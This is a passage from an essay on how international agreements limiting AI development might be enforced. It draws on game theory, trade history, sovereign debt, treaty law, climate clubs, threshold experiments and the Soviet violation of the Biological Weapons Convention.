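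The solution is a punishment that the victim does not want to cancel. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cheat can do penance by cooperating for a period while the victim defects. The victim then gets 5, rather than the 3 from an immediate fresh start, so has no reason to let the cheat off. The cheat gains 2 now but loses 3 in the next period, so a single period of penance deters cheating whenever δ is at least two thirds. The cheat also has reason to go through with it, since refusing only postpones the return to cooperation. *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (van Damme, 1989) uses this kind of punishment to show that cooperation can survive renegotiation there. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) reaches a similar conclusion for nearly all two-player games, provided the players are patient enough.

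Taken literally, penance would require the guilty AI company to do nothing while the innocent one trained its own risky model. It would be safer for the guilty company to hand over something valuable, such as computing power or the results of the forbidden run. The parties should agree on this compensation in advance, because after a breach they will be tempted to waive it.

It isn't clear that people reason this far ahead. In one version of a game tested by Embrey, Fréchette and Stacchetti, partners could choose a medium level of effort, the most that renegotiation-proof agreements could support. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that players rarely chose it. But players did punish more briefly in the games where punishments should be short under the theory.

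### What happens in the laboratory

Experimenters can't make people play forever, so after each round a computer determines at random whether the game continues. The probability that it continues serves as δ. In the earliest experiments, by Roth and Murnighan in 1978, raising this probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of players who cooperated in the first round only from 19% to 36%. Each player played only one repeated game per condition.

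Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers on later experiments, in which people played many repeated games, usually with a new partner for each game. They used these data to estimate how often players would cooperate in Roth and Murnighan's game, where the threshold for δ is one third.

| Chance that the game continues | First game played | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
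|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to how long a game is expected to continue, whereas experienced players respond strongly. This is worrying for AI agreements because governments and companies negotiating their first one on advanced models are beginners, and they may not get the equivalent of fourteen practice games.

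Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Across all the experiments, 53% of players cooperated at the start of their fifteenth game when the continuation probability (δ) was high enough to support cooperation, compared with 17% when it was not. With δ at 0.875, well above every threshold, 86% cooperated in one game but only 30% and 35% in two others.

Much of the difference comes from S, the payoff for being exploited, which a player has to weigh when unsure whether the partner will cooperate. Suppose an AI company thinks its rival will either follow grim trigger or always cheat. With the payoffs used so far and δ = 0.75, the company should cooperate if it puts the chance of grim trigger above 20%. If the payoff for being exploited were −7 instead of 0, it would need to be 67% sure, although the threshold for δ would still be 0.5. Dal Bó and Fréchette find high cooperation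 only where players need little confidence in their partner to make cooperating worthwhile. Measures that reduce the loss from being cheated, such as a right to resume training at short notice, may therefore help an agreement as much as harsher retaliation.

The experiments also suggest why people cooperate. Most play fits one of three rules: always defect, grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Altruism, gender and attitudes to risk do not reliably predict who cooperates when δ is high enough, and players mostly say that they want to earn the most points in the long run. Players also learn from strangers, and are about 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating with a new partner if their last one did. The players were not leaders of countries or companies, and they played for small sums of money, so the percentages won't carry over to AI. The motives are a better guide, because the theory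 also assumes that states and firms are self-interested.

### Why a longer future makes bargaining harder

A higher δ makes an agreement easier to enforce, but Fearon argues that it also makes one harder to reach. In Fearon's model, two states must choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Both hold out, losing the benefits of an agreement, until one gives in. They then enforce the chosen deal by grim trigger. The more the states care about the future, the more each values getting its preferred deal and the less it minds waiting, so both hold out longer.

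In one of Fearon's examples, states that discount the future by 10% a year have about a 63% chance of agreeing within a year, even when they bargain at their slowest. If they discounted it by only 5%, the average wait would double from one year to two, and that chance would fall to about 39%.

Trade talks fit the argument quite well. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions just before the American negotiators' legal authority expired. In the following decades, negotiators let several deadlines pass as the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon thinks they bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them. The early nuclear arms race looks similar. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up for ever and that America's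 bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished".

Studies of treaty talks often find that negotiators worry more about terms than about cheating. Fearon cautions, however, that governments seldom negotiate seriously over rules they think they can't enforce, so existing treaties are a poor guide to how hard enforcement would be elsewhere. For example, the serious talks on a partial nuclear test ban that began in 1963 covered tests that each side could detect for itself and left out underground tests.

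Fearon's theory is limited because it allows only two possible deals. When states can compromise between them, bargaining models don't clearly show whether patience causes delay. Fearon also calls the historical evidence preliminary and accepts that scientific disputes and domestic politics slow negotiations too.

The terms of a limit on the pace of AI development would matter a great deal, because a cap set at today's frontier could preserve the leader's advantage for as long as it lasted. If both governments feared an accident, they would agree on terms sooner because delay would seem more dangerous. If only one did, the other could hold out longer and get better terms. A one-year limit with an option to renew would lower the stakes and might be quicker to negotiate. But a government that doubted its rival would renew would have the same reason to cheat as a player in the known last round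 of a repeated game, who has no future cooperation to lose.

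## Does a reputation for keeping promises matter enough?

Breaking a promise can bring retaliation from the victim and, through a bad reputation, penalties from third parties who have lost nothing themselves but expect the cheat to treat them the same way. Hobbes relies on these third parties in his reply to the Foole, where potential allies turn the promise-breaker away. Together, third parties can impose a much larger penalty than a single victim could, but they must first hear of the breach, believe the report, and have their own reason to act on it.

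*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) shows that such penalties can keep traders honest even if no two of them ever meet twice. Under its rule, traders who cheat an honest partner must deal honestly with their next partner while that partner cheats them. This works like penance between two companies and, with the payoffs used so far, needs the same δ of two thirds, but the compensation goes to the next partner instead of the one who was cheated.

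The stranger profits from this kind of punishment. In real trade, people usually punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him, which means giving up a profitable bargain. They will still refuse if dealing with a known cheat would get them punished too. These punishments require traders to know how their partners have behaved. If traders know nothing about each other's past and never meet again, they all cheat.

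### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical case is the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants from North Africa who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, might send goods to an agent in Sicily and have no way to check what price they fetched, so the agent could report a lower price and keep the difference.

Hundreds of the traders' letters survived in the Geniza, a room where a Fustat synagogue kept discarded writings that might contain the name of God. Greif (1989) used these letters in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* to argue that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. If a known cheat later hired agents, they could cheat him without harming their own reputations.

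A merchant can have a self-interested reason to turn away a capable agent who cheated someone else. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, explains that agents stay honest for fear of losing future work. A known cheat whom nobody else will hire has little work to lose, so is more likely to cheat again. Merchants therefore prefer agents with clean records, provided they expect other merchants to shun the cheat too. If only the victim's friends are likely to react, an uninvolved merchant has no reason to refuse the cheat.

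The letters describe such penalties. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzlement, complained that a correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters and later that nobody would go into partnership with him. Greif quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg, who found that Abūn cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. In Tunisia, people who owed Yaḥyā ben Mūsā money withheld it after a merchant in Egypt accused him of keeping the proceeds of a sale. An accuser's reputation also helped others decide whom to believe. The head of the North African Jewish community reassured Yaḥyā that people remembered his accuser's earlier false claims.

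Edwards and Ogilvie dispute this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008). They show that the traders drew up formal partnerships, took disputes to Jewish courts and sometimes turned to the Muslim authorities, who could send soldiers to make a debtor pay. In their view, none of Greif's examples proves that a coalition existed.

Greif replies that he never denied the use of courts. By his count, the works his critics cite contain only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. He also argues that the "court" where they say Abūn was accused was a *majlis*, a word for any hall where people gathered. Yaḥyā's accuser had gone to a real court several times without success, and then threatened to publicise the matter as far away as Jerusalem.

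The two sides have since moved closer. In the published version of their paper, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts. According to Greif's *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, they also now say that the evidence is too thin to show how much the courts mattered. The courts probably dealt with debts, which are easy to prove, while reputation probably mattered more for keeping distant agents honest, since their cheating was hard to prove. A secret AI training run is also hard to prove, so it is more like an agent lying about a price than an unpaid debt.

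The system depended on gossip. About 15% of the content of the letters concerns how other traders behaved, and a trader who cheated could be punished only by people who heard about it. Only 2% of the agents in Greif's sample were Muslims, although Jews and Muslims cooperated widely in other ways. American and Chinese AI developers also move in largely separate circles, with different investors, customers and journalists, so a breach that ruins a company's reputation in one country may hardly affect it in the other.

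### A judge with no power to compel

Gossip becomes harder to rely on as a market grows, because no merchant can follow everyone's conduct. Milgrom and colleagues model a less demanding solution, inspired by the medieval law merchant (commercial rules applied by merchants' own judges) and the trade fairs of Champagne, in France. The judge in the model can award damages but cannot make anyone pay them. Traders never meet the same partner twice. Each earns 1 if both trade honestly and nothing if both cheat.

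| Step | What happens | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Each trader pays the judge a fee to learn whether the partner has any unpaid judgments | Traders who skip this step cannot complain later, and their partners cheat them |
| Trade | Both deal honestly if both have inquired and neither has an unpaid judgment | A cheat expects to pay damages that cancel the gain |
| Complaint | A victim pays to bring a case | The damages at least cover the cost |
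| Judgment | The judge awards damages if the complaint is valid | The basic model assumes an honest judge |
| Payment | The cheat decides whether to pay | A trader who refuses can never trade honestly again |
| Record | The judge keeps a permanent list of unpaid judgments | Every future partner will ask about it |

The damages must be large enough to deter cheating and to make complaining worthwhile, but small enough that the cheat would rather pay than give up trading. In the paper's most demanding example, cheating earns 7 instead of 1, a gain of 6. Honest trade earns two thirds per period after an inquiry fee of one third, so at δ = 0.9 all future trade is worth 6. A complaint costs the victim 3, and half of any payment is lost on its way to the victim. Damages of 6 therefore cancel the cheat's gain exactly, leave the victim just enough to cover the complaint, and equal the value of the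 future trade the cheat would lose by not paying. The system would fail if the temptation were slightly stronger or the traders slightly less patient.

The judge also has to be trustworthy. A corrupt judge might threaten to invent an unpaid judgment against an honest trader unless the trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can refuse if they expect anyone who pays once to face further demands. A trader who refuses doesn't trade that day, so the judge loses the fee. In the example above, this works only if cheating earns no more than about 6.3, so it fails when cheating earns 7. Milgrom and colleagues suspect that stopping judges from taking bribes to hide real judgments would be even harder.

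The model is doubtful as history. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie find that public authorities enforced contracts at the fairs. Even Milgrom and colleagues note that the fairs controlled who came and went and locked up merchants caught cheating.

The logic could still apply to AI. An international registry of unresolved safety breaches would need no power to punish anyone if governments, chip suppliers and large customers checked it before signing a deal. It would work best if everyone used the same registry. Milgrom and colleagues point out that a merchant could cheat at a small fair and then go back to trading in Champagne. Similarly, a developer listed in one registry could turn to partners who relied on another.

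### Why do governments repay foreign lenders?

Foreign loans to governments are a good test of whether reputation makes states keep promises to outsiders, because lenders can usually seize little if a government stops paying. In *Reputation and International Cooperation*, Tomz (2007) examines three centuries of these loans and finds that reputation guided both lending and repayment. He finds little evidence that lenders threatened military force, imposed trade sanctions or conspired to cut off governments that defaulted.

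Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, argue that reputation for repayment cannot sustain lending by itself. Suppose a country has good and bad harvests in alternate years. It borrows 20 in each bad year and repays 21 in the next good year, at 5% interest. The threat of losing future loans isn't enough to make it repay, because it could default in a good year, put about 19 of the 21 it owes into a foreign bank, and withdraw 20 when the next harvest fails. By repeating this every cycle, it would be as well protected against bad harvests as before and about 2 better off in each good year. Lenders can foresee this, so they don't lend.

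The general proof also covers unpredictable incomes. At some point, the country stops repaying and uses the money to pay in advance for insurance abroad, which protects it at least as well as the loans did. The proof assumes that a defaulter can still save and buy insurance abroad at market rates, from institutions whose courts hold them to their promises. If other countries refused its deposits or its creditors could seize them, the argument would fail. Bulow and Rogoff also accept that a default might damage more than a country's credit, for example by starting a trade war. In that case, the country could borrow only as much as the trade war would cost it.

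More recent evidence shows that defaulting does restrict a government's access to credit, but less than the complete exclusion that many models assume. Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025), in *Beyond Market Exclusion*, traced 54,881 loans and bonds issued by 120 developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2020. After a default, the median government borrowed again from a private foreign lender within nine months, whereas earlier estimates ranged from three to seven years. But more than half of its previous lenders never lent to it again. New credit fell by 53% on average, and by about 90% in the fourth year, and took more than a decade to recover fully. Much of the new money came from lenders that specialise in troubled governments.

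This fits Tomz's finding that lenders decide individually instead of organising a boycott. It doesn't refute Bulow and Rogoff, since a government with good savings could manage without the lost credit. But governments in these countries borrowed about $4.5 trillion from private foreign lenders over the period. Either saving abroad is a poorer substitute for credit than the theorem assumes, or creditors have more legal power than they first appear to have.

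In an AI agreement, a stockpile of advanced chips may play the same role as the foreign bank account. If access to chips is the reward for good behaviour, a country that has stockpiled enough of them can break its promise and rely on its stockpile.

### Do treaties change what governments do?

The political scientist Beth Simmons used a rule about currencies to look for the effects of reputation. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade or run several exchange rates at once. Members can put off accepting it, so researchers can compare those that have with those that haven't.

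In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Simmons compared policies across countries and years and found that governments bound by the article were less likely to impose restrictions. Governments were also more likely to comply if others in their region did. Simmons concluded that they complied to protect their reputation in competitive markets, and that pressure from the IMF mattered less.

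Jana von Stein's 2005 reply, *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that the governments that sign already differ from those that don't. Suppose 80% of signatories avoid restrictions, compared with 40% of other countries, but 75% of signatories would have avoided them without the treaty. The treaty then changed the behaviour of only 5% of signatories, even though the gap between the two groups is 40 percentage points. Von Stein modelled the decisions to sign and to comply together, allowing for influences on both that researchers can't observe, and found that signing had little effect of its own.

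Simmons and Daniel Hopkins responded by comparing signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found that signing had an effect. Their method can match countries only on factors researchers can measure, whereas von Stein's relies on assumptions about unmeasured factors, so neither study settles the question. Even if von Stein is right, other countries can learn something about a government's intentions from its signature. It is similarly hard to know whether voluntary AI pledges change companies' behavior, because the companies that sign may be those already doing what the pledge requires.

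### What observers conclude from a breach

A reputation exists only in the minds of observers, and they may not draw the conclusions the theory predicts. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), a study of crises before the First World War, Jonathan Mercer argued that people attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they like to circumstances. On this view, a rival that backs down gets no reputation for weakness, because observers think it had no choice, while a rival that stands firm looks aggressive by nature.

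Mercer studied reputations for standing firm, so his argument may not apply to promises. If it does, years of Chinese compliance with an AI agreement might earn little trust in Washington, while a single breach would confirm what officials there already believed. Beijing might judge American conduct the same way.

George Downs and Michael Jones raised another doubt in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002). They argued that a state has several reputations, one for each kind of agreement, because it values some agreements more than others and finds some easier to keep. A government that breaks an environmental treaty it never cared much about may still be a reliable military ally, and its allies know this. So a broken promise on AI might do little harm to a country's trade or alliances.

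Citizens do seem to mind when their own leaders go back on their word. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Tomz asked American adults to judge a president's response when one country invaded another. About a third disapproved when the president stayed out from the start, and about half disapproved when the president threatened to send troops and then didn't, although the invasion succeeded either way. Many of those who disapproved of the empty threat worried about the country's credibility. This disapproval hurts a leader, but it follows from a public threat. Voters can't punish a breach they never hear about, and some might welcome a breach that put their country ahead.

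### Secret breaches, sole suppliers and first agreements

A judge who relies on reputation cannot make up for poor detection by imposing larger fines, the way a court can. In the law merchant example, future trade is worth 6, so no trader would pay more than 6 in damages. If half of all breaches stay hidden, the expected penalty falls to 3, and a cheat who gains 6 profits on average. Doubling the damages to 12 wouldn't help, because the cheat would give up future trade rather than pay. An AI agreement that relies on reputation alone therefore needs better detection than one whose penalties the parties can increase.

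Reputation is also a weak restraint on anyone who sells something that others can't do without. Greif's merchants shunned a cheat because an honest agent could do the same job, and they hired outsiders when the extra profit outweighed the risk. Suppose a chipmaker gains 100 a year by buying from a sole supplier, and guarding against that supplier's broken promises costs 20. The chipmaker will keep buying. It may demand guarantees or look for another source, but finding one could take years. A component that gives a country leverage over stronger countries therefore also lets it break its own promises with little penalty.

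In a new field, nobody has a record. Every trader in the law merchant model begins without any unpaid judgments, so a first inquiry can't show who is honest. If Downs and Jones are right, the parties couldn't infer much about each other's behavior on AI from a good record on trade or arms control either. They could start with something easy, such as reporting accidents, but keeping an easy promise is weak evidence that a government or company will keep a hard one. Governments that have defaulted regain lenders' trust by borrowing repeatedly from those willing to take the risk, but this takes more than a decade, and a limit on the pace of AI development would have to work from its first year.

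## What can treaty members do to a violator, and has it worked?

Treaty members can agree in advance how to punish a violator, whereas traders and lenders who rely on reputation each decide alone whether to shun a cheat. But treaty members have no police, so they must carry out every penalty themselves, and most penalties hurt them too.

### Penalties in international law

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states respond to a serious breach by suspending or ending their own obligations. Under Article 60 (reprinted by AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African states), the victim in a two-party treaty may suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part. In a larger treaty, all the other members must agree to end it. A member that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any member may suspend its own duties if the breach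 radically changes everyone's position, as secret rearmament would under a disarmament treaty. A secret training run would probably do the same under a treaty limiting AI development.

The procedure is slow. A state must notify the other members and, unless the matter is urgent, wait at least three months. If another member objects, the text published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1980), allows twelve months to look for a solution and another twelve for conciliators to issue a non-binding report. A frontier developer could release several models in that time. States that suspend a treaty must also avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption. A government that responded to a breach by training a more powerful model of its own could hardly meet this condition, because it could not unlearn what it had learned from the training.

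Countermeasures can be quicker. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, uses the term for acts by an injured state that would normally break its own obligations to the violator. They are meant to restore compliance, so the treaty stays in force and the injured state must stop once the violator complies. In 1978, for example, the United States moved to ban some Air France flights after France stopped an American airline from using a smaller plane for the last leg of its route to Paris. Arbitrators accepted the response as proportionate.

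The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) require countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered". This limit makes them a weaker deterrent when breaches are hard to detect. In the prisoner's dilemma between the two AI companies, a company that cheats gains 2 and its partner loses 3. If the penalty can't go much above 3, it deters cheating only when the chance of detection is at least about two thirds.

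The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires a member to win a case before it retaliates. If the loser keeps its illegal policy, the winner may ask permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods by enough to match the continuing harm. These tariffs also raise prices for the winner's own consumers, and a small country may be unable to hurt a large one. In 2000, the WTO authorised Ecuador to retaliate against the European Union for about $200 million a year in a dispute over bananas, but Ecuador never did.

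Trade suits this kind of enforcement because members can withdraw the benefits they exchange. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts trade with human rights, where there is no such exchange. A government can't usefully respond to torture abroad by torturing its own citizens. AI safety is closer to human rights in this respect, since building an unsafe model would be a poor response to another country's unsafe model.

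### Exclusion and deposits

Members can instead deny a violator the benefits of cooperation and membership, which Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) call "outcasting". Medieval Iceland had courts but no police, and left private individuals to act against outlaws. The Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, lets members cut off postal service to a country that blocks mail in transit.

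Hathaway and Shapiro match the form of exclusion to the problem. If members would lose by excluding a violator, the treaty should make exclusion compulsory. If they might be too eager to exclude, as when protectionists welcome an excuse for tariffs, a judge should approve it first. If the victim is too weak to put pressure on the violator alone, other members should join in. And if the treaty creates a benefit that nobody can be shut out of, such as a stable climate, members should withhold a different benefit. An AI treaty would need this last approach, because a violator would still enjoy the safety that other countries' restraint provides, but could lose access to their chips, cloud services or customers. But exclusion works only on those who have something to lose by it, and it favours the powerful over the weak.

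A deposit lets treaty members punish a violator with much less harm to themselves. If each AI company hands over 3 units before a delay begins and loses them if it trains, no company gains by cheating, as long as the holder of the money detects every breach. Governments set up a similar arrangement in the 1981 agreement that ended the Tehran hostage crisis. Iran put $1 billion into an account abroad to cover claims that American companies and citizens might win against it, and promised to top the account up whenever it fell below $500 million. The account paid out more than $2 billion, even though in the 1990s Iran broke its promise to top it up. Both sides had accepted a tribunal to decide the claims. Without one, whoever held the deposit would have had a reason to invent breaches.

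| Penalty | Who pays, apart from the violator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending one's own duties | Everyone whom the treaty protected | Brings back the danger |
| Countermeasure | The injured state | Must stay proportionate |
| Authorised trade retaliation | The retaliating country's consumers | Weak against larger economies |
| Exclusion from benefits | Members that lose a supplier or customer | Needs a benefit worth keeping |
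| Forfeited deposit | Almost nobody | Needs a holder that both sides trust |

### Why large coalitions fall apart

When a danger affects many countries, each can free ride by leaving punishment to others or by staying out of the treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett found that an environmental treaty without outside penalties either has few members or achieves little.

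Suppose ten identical countries can each make an effort, a, to reduce a shared danger. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to every country, but an effort of a places a burden of a²/2 on the country making it, so each additional unit adds a larger burden than the last. A country acting alone makes 1 unit of effort. Members of a coalition of m countries count the benefit to one another, so each makes m units. Each country's benefit minus its burden is 9.5 if none cooperate and 50 if all ten join.

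Any one of the ten would do still better by leaving. The other nine would each cut their effort from 10 units to 9, and the leaver would contribute only 1 unit and end up with 81.5.

| Members | Payoff to a member that stays | Payoff to a member that leaves | Total effort by all ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 12 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 22 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 100 |

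Only a coalition of two or three members is stable. It raises total effort from 10 to at most 16, although 100 would be best for everyone.

The nine can't credibly threaten to give up altogether if anyone leaves. That would leave the deserter with 9.5, but the nine would also get only 9.5 each, when they could have 41.5 each by carrying on without it. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, makes the same point about repeated games with many players, where punishments "punish the punishers". He also considers letting countries form several coalitions at once. Ten identical countries then split into five pairs, and their average effort is still only a fifth of the best level.

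Barrett found that larger coalitions can survive, but mainly when full cooperation would achieve little more than each country acting alone. This result is less discouraging for AI than for the climate because few countries host frontier developers, so a coalition of two or three might include most of them. The limit on coalition size would become a serious obstacle if dozens of countries could afford to train advanced models.

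### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, avoided this problem. Its members agreed to stop trading those chemicals, and some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out would therefore lose suppliers and export markets, and would lose more of them as other countries joined.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) explains why this works. If a country would lose more from losing trade than it would gain from free riding, it wants to join as long as it expects the others to. When this is true of every country, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem like the stag hunt. In the ten-country example, a country gains 31.5 by leaving the full coalition. If each of the nine remaining members could make it lose 4 by refusing to trade,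 it would lose 36 in total, so it would stay.

The Protocol also helped developing countries comply. It gave them ten extra years, and from 1990 a fund financed by richer members covered their additional costs. China and India, which had stayed out, then joined, and eventually every UN member did. *Lessons for COP30*, an article from the environmental news site Earth.Org, credits the treaty with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide.

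The treaty had an easier task than most. Chemical companies developed affordable substitutes within a few years, and American officials estimated that cutting the chemicals would benefit the United States even if it acted alone. A limit on the pace of AI development has neither advantage, and no harmless substitute for faster development offers the same profits. The trade ban would still have mattered in a harder case, because it also protected firms in member countries from outside competitors, which gave members their own reason to enforce it.

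### A club with tariffs

Nordhaus proposes a similar device for the climate, a club of countries. Members would set a minimum price on carbon emissions at home, for example $25 a ton, and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Unlike most sanctions, a modest tariff can benefit the country that imposes it, because a large buyer can push foreign sellers to lower their prices.

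In one example, the United States is deciding whether to join after all the other high-income countries have. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off without tariffs but $44.1 billion better off with a 4% tariff, because it would then escape the other members' tariffs and collect its own.

Nordhaus then tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff on a model of the world economy with 15 regions. No region joined without a tariff. At $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to secure all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5% tariff secured nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, the highest tested. At medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff, and with so few members imposing it, it did little harm to those outside.

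The same could happen to an AI agreement whose members try to impose a strict limit with a mild penalty. They might get more restraint from a looser limit that most countries accept.

The model assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and Nordhaus accepts that trade law would have to change to forbid retaliation. The assumption is optimistic, given that China answered American tariffs with its own in 2018 and 2025. A more detailed model by Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, gives less optimistic but still favourable results. In that model, a climate club achieves between 33% and 68% of the best possible cut in emissions, compared with 3.4% from taxing imports only for the carbon they contain, without using the tax to punish non-members.

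### When disaster itself is the penalty

Countries might not need tariffs to enforce a treaty if breaking it would bring disaster on the violator. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that if everyone knows where a catastrophic threshold lies, "nature herself enforces an agreement" to stay on the safe side of it.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea on 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought paid every student in the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

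Eight of the ten groups reached the target. In a second version, the students knew only that disaster would cost them somewhere from €10 to €20, and all ten groups reached the target. But when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all ten groups failed to prevent disaster. They bought 77 chips on average, although they had proposed 166, and 82% of students gave less than they had pledged.

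The difference comes from how much a student gains by contributing one more chip. If the group is exactly on a known threshold of 150, a student who holds back one €1 chip saves 95 cents and loses €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip cuts the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the student who contributes it, plus the usual 5 cents, so the student spends €1 to gain 20 cents. The chip is worth €2 to the group of ten, but each student does better by holding it back.

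In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then varied the width of the range. Buying the extra chip pays for itself only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips, and behaviour changed close to that width.

| Where the threshold lies | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups sure to avoid disaster | Students who gave what they pledged |
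|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the deciding chip | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

A warning partway through may help. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which groups of six contributed over ten rounds, with ten groups in each version. When groups knew the threshold was $120, nine of the ten gave enough. When it could be anything up to $240, only three gave that much. Telling groups halfway through that the threshold was within 10% of $120 raised the number to seven, while a warning accurate to within 30% raised it only to four. With so few groups, the rise to seven could be chance, although contributions did clearly increase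 after the more precise warning.

These results matter for any danger whose threshold is unknown. Researchers don't know how capable an AI model must become before its developers lose control of it, and their estimates differ by far more than 10%. Each government can therefore conclude that one more training run will probably be safe, and by its own estimates it may be right. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did no harm in the experiment, but the students knew that even the mildest one would cost them €10. Governments that doubt any disaster would follow have less reason to hold back than the students did. An agreement can set a precise limit, for example on computing power, but exceeding it slightly doesn't automatically cause a disaster, so members still need a penalty.

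### Do states comply only because treaties require little?

Some lawyers think this emphasis on penalties is a mistake. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states keep most of their treaty promises most of the time. Governments negotiate treaties that suit them, and find it easier to follow a settled rule than to reconsider it every day. When they break a treaty, it is usually because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the money or skill to comply, or they need more time. Sanctions are costly and rare, so Chayes and Chayes recommended openness, discussion and practical help instead.

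George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply because most treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. In the ten-country example, every country would comply with a treaty requiring 1 unit of effort, but the treaty would change nothing. If it required 2 units, a country could gain 0.5 by cutting its effort back to 1. If it required 10, the gain would be 40.5. The penalty needed to prevent cheating therefore grows much faster than the obligation.

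Russia's conduct under the Montreal Protocol offers some support for each side. In 1995, Russia announced that it could not meet the deadline for ending production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production by 2000. Lack of money was an obstacle, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but Russia faced export restrictions as well as receiving help.

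The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman's team searched 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall.

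Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that in these five fields, enforcement provisions such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design feature linked to better results, unlike provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency. Treaties also tended to achieve less when more countries negotiated them, possibly because each compromise weakened the text.

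This supports Downs and colleagues, but less strongly than it seems. Governments choose which treaties to give penalties to, and may choose those they already intend to keep. Von Stein raised the same problem about the IMF's currency rule. An average across a whole field also hides successes like the Montreal Protocol. And the effects were larger around the time of signing than after a treaty became legally binding, which suggests that the persuasion Chayes and Chayes valued accounts for some of the effect.

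The right approach probably depends on the obligation. A government that fails to report an AI accident may have misunderstood the rule or lack trained staff, and help could fix both. A government that secretly exceeds a limit on the pace of development is more likely doing it on purpose.

### Three breakdowns

The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, while building a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The Convention had no inspectors to check this claim, and formal complaints went to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Responding with its own biological weapons was also unattractive to the United States, which had given them up partly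 because it thought they had little military use. The programme remained secret until defectors described it, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

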